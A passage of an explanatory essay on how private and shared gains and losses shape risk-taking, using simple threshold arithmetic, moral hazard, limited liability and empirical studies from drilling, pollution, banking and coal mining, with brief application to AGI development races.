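# Private and shared gains and losses in risky technology, and the moral hazard they create

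## Who gets the gains and who bears the losses

The possible gains and losses from a risky project can fall on different people. The gold miners and emigrants of the nineteenth century staked mostly their own lives and savings, for gains that would mostly be theirs. The officials who ran the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, took risks on behalf of people who had no say. The companies now racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI able to do a wide range of mental work at or above human level) may be doing so too. Economists, lawyers and moral philosophers all study this separation of gains from losses because it means a decision can look sensible to the person who makes it and still be bad for nearly everybody else.

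The private share of a gain or loss is the fraction that falls on the people who decide whether to take the risk. The share that falls on anyone else, whether taxpayers, neighbours or everyone alive, is socialised. The term does not imply public ownership here. Gains and losses can each be mostly private or mostly socialised, giving four combinations.

A prospector who buys his own tools and works alone has a private upside and a private downside, since he keeps any gold he finds and bears the loss if he finds none or dies. When the state has to rescue a bank, the upside is private and the downside is socialised. Shareholders and managers kept the profits of the good years, and taxpayers cover the losses of the bad one. In a dangerous vaccine trial, the upside is socialised and the downside is private, because millions of people gain if the vaccine works but the volunteer falls ill if it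 does harm. Both are socialised in a wartime state project, where a government spends public money, and may expose the public to danger, for a victory the public shares.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1985), in *Who Benefits?*, similarly sorted economic systems by who benefits and who bears the losses. He described three of the four combinations of private and shared gains and losses. Under pure private enterprise, the same person takes the profit and the loss. On an unmanaged common pasture, the herdsman keeps the increase in his herd while the whole community bears the damage to the grass, which "actually pays the individual decision maker to make the wrong decision". Under socialism, the community takes both the profit and the loss. His scheme leaves out the volunteer's case, a private loss for a shared gain. Hardin remarked of socialism that only individuals can make decisions for a community,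 and nobody can assume that these delegates want what everyone else wants. The same is true of any state project. A minister who approves a dangerous wartime programme has a citizen's tiny share in the victory and in the danger, but also has a career to consider.

Economists call the damaged pasture an externality, a cost or benefit to others for which the decision-maker neither pays nor is paid. The protection that strangers get from the volunteer's vaccine is a beneficial externality. Internalising an externality means making the decision-maker bear the cost or receive the benefit that would otherwise go to others. A loss can fall on someone else without being an externality. When an insured house burns, the insurer bears the loss, but the owner has paid for that through a fair premium.

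Whether gains and losses are private or shared is a matter of degree. The prospector may leave behind debts and a family, and the people who buy his gold also gain. Georgius Agricola's mining treatise of 1556, which Hardin quotes, lists the neighbours' complaints: devastated fields, felled woods, and streams so poisoned by the washing of ore that the fish died or fled. Hardin adds the harm to the miners, whose lungs were damaged and working lives shortened while the mine owners prospered. Mining is therefore like the prospector's case if the miner made the decision, but much closer to the rescued bank's if the owner made it.

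Whether a gain or loss is private or shared also depends on whose viewpoint one takes. For a company's owners, customers and neighbours are outsiders. For the nation, those people count and foreigners are the outsiders. A wartime project may look wholly socialised to a minister, but for the nation as a single actor the victory is a private gain, and the losses are partly socialised if fallout or a longer war harms people abroad. Humanity as a whole is the only group with no outsiders, though it includes people not yet born, who have no vote.

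### The phrase about gains and losses

The rescued bank's combination of private gains and shared losses has had a slogan for about a century. Garson O'Toole (2024), in *Saying Origin*, collected dated examples for the American Dialect Society's mailing list. The earliest is from a 1924 book on the economic theories of Major C. H. Douglas, in which W. H. Wakinshaw mocked men who prided themselves on "individualizing their profits and socializing their risks". In the same sentence, he wrote that nearly everyone else had done the reverse between 1914 and 1918, presumably by serving in the war. O'Toole lists further versions from 1952 and from October and November 1971. By March 1977, Gene R. La Rocque was accusing his targets of wanting to "socialize the risks and privatize the profits", close to the modern form. Because the wording varies so much, the 1924 example is better treated as the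 earliest found than as the origin.

Hardin's 1985 version was "Commonize Costs and Privatize Profits". He thought a disconcertingly large number of great business fortunes came from quietly doing this, though he offered no count. The phrase became widespread again with the financial crisis of 2008. Popik's *Socialism for the rich and capitalism for the poor* records the economist Nouriel Roubini calling the American bank rescue "privatizing the gains and socializing the losses". The slogan gives the direction of the problem but not its size. Simple arithmetic gives both, and also shows that the problem sometimes runs in the opposite direction.

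### Two thresholds

Suppose that a project either succeeds and brings a total gain G, or, with probability p, fails and brings a total harm H instead. Both totals include everyone affected. The expected gain is (1 − p)G and the expected harm is pH, so society as a whole should proceed if (1 − p)G is larger than pH. Rearranged, the condition is

p < G / (G + H).

The right-hand side is society's risk threshold, the highest probability of disaster at which the project still looks worthwhile. Now let the decision-maker receive a share a of the gain and bear a share b of the harm. Someone who looks only at their own account compares (1 − p)aG with pbH, and proceeds if

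p < aG / (aG + bH).

Suppose a project offers a gain of 100 if it goes well and a harm of 1,000 if it goes badly. Society should accept it only if the risk of harm is below a threshold of 100/1,100, or 9.1%. A decision-maker who receives 10% of the gain and bears 1% of the harm stands to gain 10 or lose 10, so the private threshold is 10/20, or 50%. The decision-maker will therefore take the project at any risk between 9.1% and 50%, even though society should refuse it. At a risk of 30%, for instance, the decision-maker expects a net gain of 4 (a gain of 7 minus a loss of 3), while society expects a net loss of 230 (a gain of 70 minus a loss of 300).

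Different shares can make a decision-maker too cautious instead. Suppose the decision-maker receives 2% of a gain of 100 and bears all of a harm of 1,000, which is roughly the vaccine volunteer's position. The project is then worth the risk to them only if the chance of harm is below 2/1,002, or about 0.2%. At a risk of 1%, society would come out ahead by 89 on average (99 minus 10), but the decision-maker would expect to lose about 8 and so declines. Decision-makers in this position turn down useful projects, and nobody notices because a refused project causes no visible damage.

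When a equals b, the shares cancel and the two thresholds are the same, whatever the common value. By this arithmetic, a person with one thousandth of the gain and one thousandth of the harm will choose as society would. In practice, salary, prestige or curiosity easily outweigh so small a stake, and the formula accounts for them only if a includes them.

The comparison is simpler in odds. Society should proceed if the odds of disaster, p/(1 − p), are below G/H. The decision-maker proceeds if they are below (a/b) × G/H, so the decision-maker's limit is a/b times society's. In the example, society will accept odds of up to 1 to 10. A decision-maker whose ratio of a to b is 10 will accept up to even odds, and one whose ratio is 0.02 will accept only up to 1 to 500.

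The formula also shows how much the threshold depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Suppose the company above, which receives 10% of the gain and bears 1% of the harm, is in a country whose people, including the company's owners, would receive 60% of the gain and bear 20% of the harm. The threshold is 50% for the company, 60/260 (about 23%) for the country, and 9.1% for humanity. A national regulator who served the country's interests perfectly would stop the company's worst gambles but still approve some that are bad for the world.

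Published models of AI development contain a similar gap. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), developers choose between safe work and unsafe work that is s times as fast but carries a probability of disaster. Safe development is better for the group when that probability exceeds 1 − 1/s, but developers settle into it only when the probability exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe work is better for the group and prevails. Above 78%, the same is true of safe work. Between the two, developers drift into unsafe work even though safe work would be better for the group. The gap in this model comes from competition for speed, whereas in the simple formula it comes from unequal shares.

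In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013), the investor and essayist Nassim Taleb and the philosopher Constantine Sandis propose a rule of thumb for closing the gap, which is that anyone whose action may harm others should face some damage themselves. Their main example is the corporate manager, who collects a bonus in a good year but pays no penalty in a bad one. By their account, American stocks cost investors up to two trillion dollars between 2000 and 2010 compared with holding cash or treasury bills, while managers received more than four hundred billion in compensation. For such a manager, a is positive and b is near zero, and as b approaches zero the private threshold approaches 100%.

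"Some damage" is a loose standard, however, and the arithmetic shows that too much exposure distorts decisions just as too little does. Taleb and Sandis admire Hammurabi's code, under which a builder was put to death if his house collapsed and killed its owner. The builder stood to lose as much as the owner did, but he earned only a fee, a fraction of what a sound house was worth to the family in it. If he could choose only whether to build, he would turn down many houses worth building. The code still had a benefit, because he could also dig better foundations. He knew more about them than the owner or any inspector, and the threat gave him a reason to use that knowledge. The formula leaves out this benefit because it treats p as fixed. It covers only the choice of whether to go ahead. Moral hazard is the incentive to take more risk or less care because someone else bears part of the loss,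 and the care people take after going ahead is at least as large a part of it as that choice.

### What the formula leaves out

Development costs are the most obvious omission. If the project costs an amount I that the decision-maker pays whatever happens, society's threshold becomes (G − I)/(G + H), and the private one (aG − I)/(aG + bH). With I = 5 and the shares of 10% and 1%, society's threshold falls from 9.1% to 8.6%, while the private threshold falls from 50% to 25%. With I = 12, the decision-maker will not proceed at any level of risk, because their share of the gain is less than the cost, although society would still accept a risk of 8%. Equal shares no longer guarantee agreement either. If a and b are both 10% and the decision-maker pays the whole cost of 5, the private threshold is 4.5%, about half of society's. The decision-maker then rejects some projects that society would accept,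 which is the usual argument for subsidising research and the opposite of the worry about reckless projects.

A loss of this kind narrows the gap but does not close it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a leader and a follower in a race to AGI, in which a failed deployment ruins both. The leader deploys once the prize is worth at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the development cost, π is the chance that deployment goes safely and D is each player's loss from ruin. A planner who cares about both players requires (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π. The leader deploys too soon because it counts all of its own losses but not the follower's. With a 90% chance of safety, a loss of 100 each and a development cost of 10, the leader requires a prize of about 22 and the planner one of about 33. Without the development cost, the planner's minimum would be exactly double the leader's.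 In the terms used above, the ratio of a to b is 2, because the winner takes the whole prize but suffers half of the total loss.

The formula also ignores risk aversion. It values a coin toss between 0 and 100 at exactly 50, but most people with a mortgage would accept less than 50 if it were certain. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) includes a version of its model in which a household can veto AI development. If the breakthrough comes and humanity survives it, total consumption always jumps by the same factor, but the household's share may rise or fall. Above a certain degree of risk aversion, the household vetoes development even when development is efficient for society and the veto is costly. Under complete markets, where people can insure against every outcome, the household can secure its old share of the larger total, and at the same veto cost it no longer vetoes. The household therefore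 refuses development in this model because it can't insure against a smaller share. Such insurance can't protect against extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect a claim.

Averaging is least trustworthy when losses are irreversible. Suppose a society faces twenty projects like the one above, one after another, each with a 5% risk of disaster. Each passes the test, with an expected surplus of 45, but the chance of at least one disaster among the twenty is 64%. If a disaster costs 1,000 and life goes on, the series is still a good bet. If the first disaster ends the series and everything else people might have done, 1,000 was too low a value for H, which should have included all the gains that could no longer happen. The formula allows a larger H, but it makes it easy to write down a finite, familiar-looking figure for a loss from which people cannot recover.

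The estimated probability of harm may also be wrong. Taleb and Sandis note that small calibration errors in a model can turn a risk of one in a million into one in fifty, and give the risks taken at the Fukushima nuclear plant as their example. With a harm of 1,000, the error would not change the decision, because both figures are below society's threshold of 9.1%. With a harm of 100,000, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, so the project is worth the risk to society at one in a million but not at one in fifty. A personal stake does not prevent excessive optimism either. Taleb and Sandis concede that some chief executives put too much of their own money into their companies and take more risk as a result. Bearing the same share of the losses as of the gains makes a decision-maker want what is best for society, but their beliefs about the risk may still be mistaken.

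Finally, the gain may arrive whether or not the harm occurs. The herdsman gets his extra cow even though the pasture suffers, and a factory sells its goods even if its waste later turns out to be poisonous. Society should then proceed when p is below G/H, and the decision-maker proceeds when p is below aG/bH. In the running example, society's threshold rises only from 9.1% to 10%, but the private threshold rises from 50% to 100%, so the decision-maker has no reason to stop unless the harm is certain.

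### How much of the gain innovators keep

A serious objection to applying any of this to new technology is that innovators keep very little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated Schumpeterian profits, the profits firms make by capturing the returns from their innovations. In a 2004 paper covering the United States from 1948 to 2001, he found that producers captured "only a minuscule fraction" of the social returns from technological advance. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005) reached the same conclusion with estimates for major industries and the non-farm business economy. In a letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2018) drew the implication that about 98% of the benefits of innovation go to the general public. If that is right, the gains from technology are mostly shared, and it is mostly wrong to call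 them privatised.

Other work supports the broad picture. Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, tried to account for the ways one firm's research helps or hurts others, such as through imitation or by taking their business. They concluded that even on conservative assumptions the social benefits are many times the investment. *Fact of the Week* (2021), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, puts their result at five dollars of social gain for each dollar of research and development. This estimate and the 2% cannot describe shares of the same quantity. An innovator who spent a dollar, created five and kept 2% would get ten cents back, and few firms would invest on those terms. The 2% is probably profit beyond the ordinary return that repays the investment. If so, it is a reasonable value for *a* once development costs are excluded.

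With a set at 2%, the results depend entirely on b. The table keeps the gain at 100 and the harm at 1,000, so society's threshold is 9.1% throughout.

| Share of gain (a) | Share of harm (b) | Ratio a/b | Decision-maker's threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| 2% | 10% | 0.2 | 2.0% |
| 2% | 2% | 1 | 9.1% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 10 | 50% |
| 2% | 0.02% | 100 | 91% |

An innovator with 2% of the gain is far too cautious at the top of the table and far too bold at the bottom, so you can't predict which error to expect just from knowing that the innovator's share of the gain is small. Behavior depends on the ratio of that share to the innovator's share of the harm, so someone with 10% of the gain and 1% of the harm behaves exactly like someone with 2% and 0.2%.

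The public's 98% share of the gains should make it more willing to run the risk. Society's threshold already reflects this, because G is the whole gain and not just the innovator's part, so treating the 98% as a further reason for leniency would count it twice.

Nordhaus measured only gains, so his estimate can't be used to find b. For ordinary innovation, b is probably high, because the main loss when a new product fails is usually the money that the firm and its investors spent on it. Suppose a firm can lose at most 8 on a project that would produce a gain of 100, of which the firm would keep 2. If failure costs the firm those 8 and hurts nobody else, the project is worth trying for the firm only when the chance of failure is below 2/10, or 20%. For society, the threshold is 100/108, or about 93%. A project with an even chance of failing is therefore well worth trying for society but a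 poor bet for the firm. In such cases the objection is correct, and the public should want innovators to be bolder than they are.

Now suppose failure does 1,000,000 of harm to the world at large. The firm can still lose only 8, because limited liability caps its owners' losses at what they invested. A judgment-proof firm, meaning one unable to pay for the harm it caused, would be in the same position without that rule. The firm's threshold therefore stays at 20%, while society's falls to about 0.01%. The firm still keeps 2% of the gains, but its share of the harm has dropped from 100% to less than a thousandth of one percent. Once a loss exceeds what the decision-maker can pay, further increases in the harm lower society's threshold but not the private one. The same innovator can thus be too timid about products that might flop and too bold about products that might cause a catastrophe.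 An AI company's revenues, however large or small, determine only the top half of the ratio, which covers the gains.

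## What moral hazard is and what it is not

English insurers were using the term "moral hazard" widely by the late nineteenth century, often for customers they suspected of fraud, such as a merchant who might burn down his own warehouse. Economists stopped using the term to imply dishonesty in the 1960s. After Kenneth Arrow's 1963 essay on medical care revived interest in the problem, Mark Pauly pointed out in 1968 that a patient who sees the doctor more often because an insurer pays is only responding to a lower price, as honest people do.

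In its strict sense, moral hazard requires a contract under which one party bears a loss but can't observe how much care the other takes to prevent or limit it. An insurer that could observe this care would require it in the policy and refuse to pay when customers neglected it. Because it can't, it leaves part of each loss with the customer, for example through a deductible, and customers end up with less protection than they would like to buy. Bengt Holmström's 1979 paper "Moral Hazard and Observability" covers anyone who acts on another's behalf, such as an employee, and shows that the best contract uses any additional signal that carries information about the hidden action.

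Many people, including economists, use the term more loosely, for any case where someone else bears part of the loss. This looser meaning covers bank rescues and dangerous technologies. It also covers cases where the parties have no contract and the risky conduct is easy to observe.

### One factory, several problems

Suppose a factory keeps solvent in a tank beside a river, and the tank's valves should be checked every month. The owner buys full insurance against leaks. The insurer sets the premium assuming the checks will continue, but can't see whether they do. The owner no longer loses anything from a leak, and so stops paying for the checks. This is moral hazard in the strict sense, and the insurer could reduce it with a deductible or a sensor on the valve.

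Suppose instead that the factory has no insurance and pours a little solvent into the river every day through a pipe that anyone can see. The fishermen downstream lose part of their catch. This is a plain externality. The discharge isn't hidden, and the fishermen have no contract with the factory, so watching the pipe would give them no power over what comes out of it. A tax on the solvent or a right to sue would give the owner a reason to stop, but a sensor would not.

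Adverse selection also involves something hidden from the insurer, but the hidden thing is a fact about the customer rather than an action. Suppose two factories can buy insurance at the same price, and one has a corroded tank that only its owner knows about. The owner of the sound tank finds the premium too high and goes without, while the owner of the corroded one buys. Neither owner becomes less careful afterwards. The insurer ends up insuring the worse tank, which it could have avoided by inspecting before it sold the policy.

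The principal-agent problem is a wider category than moral hazard. If the owner (the principal) hires a manager (the agent) to run the factory, their interests may differ, and the manager will know more about what happens there. He may skip the valve checks to meet a cost target, which is moral hazard. He may also have lied about his training to get the job, which is adverse selection. Both are problems for the owner even if the solvent never reaches the river.

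Finally, imagine an uninsured owner who lives beside the tank with his children and drinks from the river. An engineer has told him the valves are failing, but he still doesn't check them. This is recklessness, the conscious disregard of a serious risk. He would already bear the worst of the loss himself, so changing who pays is unlikely to make him more careful, and somebody has to take the tank away from him.

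Like the fishermen harmed by the factory, most possible victims of a dangerous technology have not insured its developer, lent to it or bought from it. Strictly speaking, the harm the developer may do them is an externality, although it is a risk rather than a daily discharge. Lawyers call such people involuntary creditors once they have a claim. Muchlinski (2010), in *Limited liability and multinational enterprises*, argues that a corporate group can escape responsibility to them by placing a separate company between itself and its victims, and so shift risks onto them that the group is better able to bear.

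The choice of label has practical consequences. An insurer or a bank that expects carelessness can raise its price, add conditions or refuse the deal. A stranger has no contract with the developer and can do none of these things, even if the developer publishes every detail of its safety work. Hidden action makes matters worse, because courts and regulators can protect strangers only if they can find out what the developer did. The same developer may also create moral hazard in the strict sense for its lenders, its insurers and any government that has promised to help it. The term can be used loosely for the developer's position towards everybody, as long as nobody concludes that better monitoring alone would solve the problem.

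### How losses reach other people

Limited liability is the most familiar route. Suppose a woman with a fortune of 5,000 owns the factory outright, and a leak would do 1,000 of harm. A court can make her pay all of it. If she first transfers the factory to a company with assets of 100, the court can normally take only the 100, even though the factory is as dangerous as before. The rule is useful because it lets people invest in companies they can't supervise and spread their savings over many of them. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) cites Easterbrook and Fischel's argument that many of these benefits don't extend to a parent company that owns a subsidiary. On that view, it makes sense that courts are readier to impose liability on parents than on individual shareholders.

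Someone who owns only 100 cannot pay damages above that amount, so they are judgment-proof even without a company to limit their liability. Steven Shavell gave this problem its standard analysis in 1986. Being judgment-proof can weaken the incentive to take care. For example, a firm with assets of 100 has a tank with a 10% chance of leaking and doing 1,000 of harm. A better valve costing 30 would cut that chance to 5%. This would reduce the expected harm from 100 to 50, so the valve is worth its cost to society. But the firm can never pay more than 100, so its own expected payment would fall only from 10 to 5, and it doesn't spend 30 to save 5.

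The firm would need assets of more than 600 for the valve to be worth buying. The example slightly understates the firm's reasons to buy, because victims can't collect money the firm has already spent on the valve. With the old valve, the firm's owners end up with 90 on average (a 90% chance of keeping 100). With the new one, they end up with 66.5 (a 95% chance of keeping 70). Buying the new valve therefore leaves the owners 23.5 worse off on average, rather than 25, so they still wouldn't buy it.

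Judgment-proofness weakens a firm's incentive to prevent accidents, and it can remove the incentive to make them less severe. Suppose a wall around the tank would cost 1 and reduce the harm from a leak from 1,000 to 200. With a 10% chance of a leak, the wall would reduce society's expected loss by 80, but it would save the firm nothing, because either amount of damage would bankrupt it. The effect on severity may be the more worrying one for technologies that might cause very large accidents, since containment and emergency plans are most valuable in accidents that would ruin the developer anyway.

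Shavell's analysis also covers the decision to operate at all, because a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes may profit from a factory that leaves society worse off.

Lenders can lose to a firm's owners in a similar way. Michael Jensen and William Meckling described this in 1976, and economists now call it risk-shifting. Suppose a firm owes its lenders 100 and can choose between two projects. The safe one will leave it with 110. The risky one has a 40% chance of leaving it with 200 and a 60% chance of leaving it with 20. That averages 92, which is 18 less than the safe project. But the owners keep whatever remains after the debt, which is 10 from the safe project and an average of 40 from the risky one. If the firm takes the risky project, the lenders' expected repayment falls from 100 to 52. Lenders know this, so they charge for the risk or write conditions into the loan.

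An expected rescue weakens that response. Suppose a bank borrows 100 and has a 10% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing. Ignoring ordinary interest, a lender must ask for about 111 to break even. If the lender believes the government would repay the loan in four defaults out of five, it needs to ask for only about 102. The bank's borrowing cost falls from 11% to 2%, although its investments are as risky as before.

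The rescue of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management is a standard example. In 1998 William McDonough, head of the New York Federal Reserve, helped the firms that had dealt with the fund take it over and so avoid losses. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, criticized the rescue. Alan Greenspan, the chairman at the time, conceded the moral hazard but said that the world economy was at stake. The economist Tyler Cowen concluded that creditors came to expect the Federal Reserve to cover their losses on loans to unsound institutions. How much this expectation contributed to the crisis of 2008 is disputed. Shareholders lose heavily before any rescue arrives, and the American government let Lehman Brothers fail. Some evidence also suggests that the big banks did not see the crisis coming, in which case they can't have been counting on a rescue from it.

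### What happens when liability changes

These arguments predict that firms will take less care when they can escape part of the loss. This is hard to test because firms that can escape losses usually differ from other firms in other ways. A few changes in the law have given researchers better comparisons.

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas producers to buy financial cover for environmental damage that they could not pay for themselves. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to study the law's effects. Each producer had to comply when its annual licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months and firms could not change them, so Boomhower could compare the output of producers already under the rule with that of producers not yet under it. Many of these firms were tiny. Three-fifths had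 annual revenue below about $251,000, and one-fifth below about $27,000, according to the paper's online appendix.

The small firms reacted strongly and the large ones hardly at all. Among the smallest fifth of established producers, 28% left the industry in the year the rule came in, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the figure was 7% in both years. The oil and gas output of the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5% when the rule reached them, whereas licence renewals in other years had no measurable effect. Small firms also transferred 13% of their high-quality leases to other operators that year, compared with about 4% in a normal year.

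Environmental damage fell as well. Departing firms had been abandoning about 16 unplugged wells a month, and afterwards they abandoned about 3. Violations of water-protection rules per lease fell by about a quarter overall and by a third among the smallest 80% of firms. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that some of the improvement came from small drillers with the worst records leaving the market rather than behaving better. Shavell's analysis predicts this too, since some of those firms were probably profitable only because other people bore part of their costs.

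Of the outcomes in the study, well blowouts are the closest to a serious accident, but the evidence on them is weaker. Blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69%, or by an estimated 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. Both drops are large, but he could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so the estimates rely on statewide totals before and after a single date.

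The rule did not end the problem in Texas. The energy think tank IEEFA reports that the state's liability for plugging abandoned wells has grown by an average of 22% a year since 2016, and that the cost of plugging a well more than doubled over the same period, to about $55,600. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes how this happens across the American oil industry. Large companies sell a field after its best years, and the wells pass through ever smaller owners until the last one goes bankrupt. In effect, the large company has passed the loss to a judgment-proof firm. States require such small bonds that the last owner has little reason to plug the wells and get the money back.

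Akey and Appel studied a legal change in the opposite direction. The Superfund law of 1980 allows the American government to make polluters pay for cleaning up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million each. Before the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods*, courts in some regions made a parent company pay an insolvent subsidiary's cleanup bill if the parent had the power to control the subsidiary. The Supreme Court ruled that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. Courts in other regions already used a narrow test, so the study used plants there as the comparison group. It covered 6,953 parent companies and compared plants with the same parent and plants using the same chemicals.

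Over the next five years, the plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5–9% relative to the others. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to equipment and processes to prevent pollution. Akey and Appel found no detectable change in output or employment, so the plants were apparently making the same goods with less care, as in the example of the valve. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries close to insolvency, where the parent's protection matters most. The increase was modest, and cheap measures such as better record-keeping did not decline, but regulation and the subsidiaries' own liability still gave the parents other reasons for care.

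*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) examines the personal wealth of bank managers in New England between 1867 and 1880. Under the older law, a husband's creditors could generally claim property that his wife had brought to the marriage. New laws protected that property, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. Two bankers in the same position could therefore have quite different amounts to lose, depending on when they married.

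Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Koudijs and colleagues found the strongest effects among the bankers whose liability had fallen the most. Bankers who married later may have been younger or differed in some other way, but a simple difference in age would not explain this pattern. These findings are probably the most direct evidence that the personal exposure of the people in charge affects the risks an institution takes.

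### Evidence that points the other way

After states restructured their electricity markets, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's nuclear reactors to independent companies that could keep the profits. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared reactors that were sold with reactors that were not. She found that safety improved after the sales, even though private owners would seem to have a reason to cut corners, since the worst accident would cost far more than they could pay. The plants also generated more electricity.

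The likely explanation is that a reactor earns money only while it is running. Many of the faults that worry a safety regulator also shut the plant down, so the owner bears much of the cost of neglecting them and has a financial reason to be careful. Hausman's results are good evidence that profit-seeking owners are not always more dangerous, but much weaker evidence about meltdowns, which are so rare that Hausman had to rely on lesser events. A company can be excellent at preventing faults that interrupt its operations and still spend too little on preventing a meltdown that would put it out of business.

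The evidence on risk-shifting against lenders is mixed too. Akey and Appel cite several studies in which financially troubled firms took more risk, but also work by Andrade and Kaplan (1998), Gormley and Matsa (2011) and Gilje (2016) that does not fit the theory. This may be because lenders can protect themselves by setting conditions, watching the accounts and calling in loans, none of which the neighbours of a chemical plant can do. If so, firms might still shift risk onto strangers even when they don't shift it onto lenders.

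Psychologists have tested whether people take more risk when somebody else will live with the result. On average, the difference seems tiny. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between choices for oneself and choices for others. But with money at stake, people took more risk for others than for themselves when researchers presented the outcomes as gains, and less when researchers presented them as losses. A second meta-analysis, *Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020), found an average difference of only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

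Most of this research used students or other members of the public, who may not behave like people who decide for others at work. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, therefore ran four experiments in Norway with 1,337 participants, including financial advisers at a trade union, local government leaders and hospital leaders. In scenarios about pensions, layoffs and pay, each participant chose between a safe and a risky option, either for themselves or for a client or colleague. Mayiwar found no consistent difference between those choosing for themselves and those choosing for someone else. Participants did take more risk in all four experiments when the same options were described as losses, so the task could detect an influence on their choices. But the choices were hypothetical, and each experiment was too small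 to detect a slight difference reliably.

Moral hazard requires a reward for the person taking the risk, and Mayiwar's experiments had no such reward. A financial adviser who gambled with a client's pension would lose nothing if it went badly and gain nothing if it went well. The Texas driller, by contrast, kept the money he saved by not plugging a well. The experiments mostly test whether people care less about outcomes that happen to someone else, and people seem to care only slightly less, if at all. These results are therefore not evidence against moral hazard. Together, the laboratory and field evidence suggests that the temptation to profit at others' expense matters more than indifference to them, though no study here measures the two side by side.

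### Skin in the game

The New England bankers are good evidence for Taleb and Sandis's rule that people who could harm others should also have something to lose. Taleb and Sandis regard the rule as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

They also give a reason for it that doesn't depend on incentives. Exposure works as a filter, because people who take foolish risks lose their money or their position and can't go on harming others. A dangerous driver's own accident may eventually take him off the road, even if the prospect of it never made him slow down. This filter works best when failures are frequent and small. If the first failure kills thousands of people, it removes the person responsible too late. A shared ruin, which also strikes those who abstained from the risk, would leave nothing for the filter to protect.

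The owners of the firm with the leaking tank already have a stake, since a leak would cost them everything they put into the company. They still refuse to buy the valve, because their investment equals only a tenth of the harm. Yet they would satisfy a rule that required only that owners have a stake.

The rule also fails when people misjudge the risk. Suppose the factory's owner can pay for the whole 1,000 of harm, and the law will make her pay it. The valve would cut the chance of a leak from 10% to 5%, but she is overconfident and believes it would cut it from 1% to 0.5%. She expects the valve to save her 5 and cost 30, so she doesn't buy it. Underestimating the risk by a factor of ten has the same effect as having assets that cover only a tenth of the harm. In principle, a penalty of ten times the harm would correct her decision, but she would need 10,000 to pay it.

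Overconfident people risk their own lives too. Speeding drivers are in the car that may crash, and the reckless owner beside the river was drinking the water. A sincere willingness to share the danger shows that someone believes a project is safe, but outsiders can easily mistake it for proof that they are right.

A personal stake can even put the wrong people in charge. Suppose a project has a 10% risk of disaster, and society should accept it only if the risk is below 9.1%. Several people could lead it, and each would receive the same share of the gain as of the harm. Their honest estimates of the risk range from 4% to 20%. Everyone whose estimate is above 9.1% will turn the job down, including anyone who has estimated the risk correctly. Whoever accepts will have underestimated the risk, despite being fully exposed to it.

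## Miners and immigrants, who risked mostly their own lives

An overconfident prospector who goes into the mountains alone may die of his mistake, but most people would call that his own affair. A dangerous venture is the venturer's own affair when it meets four conditions:

- he consents to it;
- he knows the odds, at least roughly;
- he could refuse, because he has some tolerable alternative;
- any harm stays with people who have also consented.

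A venture can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A man who takes a job in a mine has consented, but if the owner hid a cracked roof from him, he doesn't know the odds. If his children will go hungry without the wage, he could hardly refuse. And if the mine's waste poisons a village downstream, his consent doesn't justify the risk to the villagers. Theories of wrongful risk differ over what follows when a condition fails, but under most of them, a risk that meets all four needs little further defence.

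### Coal miners

According to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, the death rate in American soft-coal mines rose from 2.52 per thousand workers a year in 1890–1894 to 3.53 in 1900–1904, while the rate in British mines fell from 1.61 to 1.28. At the 1900–1904 rates, a man who spent twenty years in the mines had about a 7% chance of dying there in America, compared with 2.5% in Britain.

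Geology explains part of the gap. American coal lay near the surface and was cheap, so owners left pillars of it standing to hold up the roof and had miners work in separate rooms, with much blasting. This method produced more coal per worker and more deaths. Miners agreed to take the job, but owners chose the method and had little reason to choose a safer one, because a miner's death cost them so little. An employer usually owed nothing if the danger was an ordinary part of the job, if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if the victim had been careless. *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) combined surveys from the early 1900s and found that about 43% of the families of men who died in industrial accidents received nothing. The average payment, including those families, was 56% of a year's earnings.

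The rule about ordinary dangers, called assumption of risk, can be defended on grounds of consent. A miner who knows the work is dangerous can hold out for higher pay and spend the extra on accident insurance. If he does, the employer has already paid for the loss.

Miners did get some extra pay for the risk. Vitaliano (2019) used data on 694 Pennsylvania mining establishments in 1915 to estimate that this extra pay was equivalent to $6,020 per expected death, or about $6 a year for each additional one-in-a-thousand yearly risk of dying. At 3.5 deaths per thousand, the premium would have been about $21 a year, roughly 3% of an average American worker's earnings at the time. Vitaliano converts the $6,020 to about $400,000 at current prices and wages, whereas modern estimates for workplace risk run to several million.

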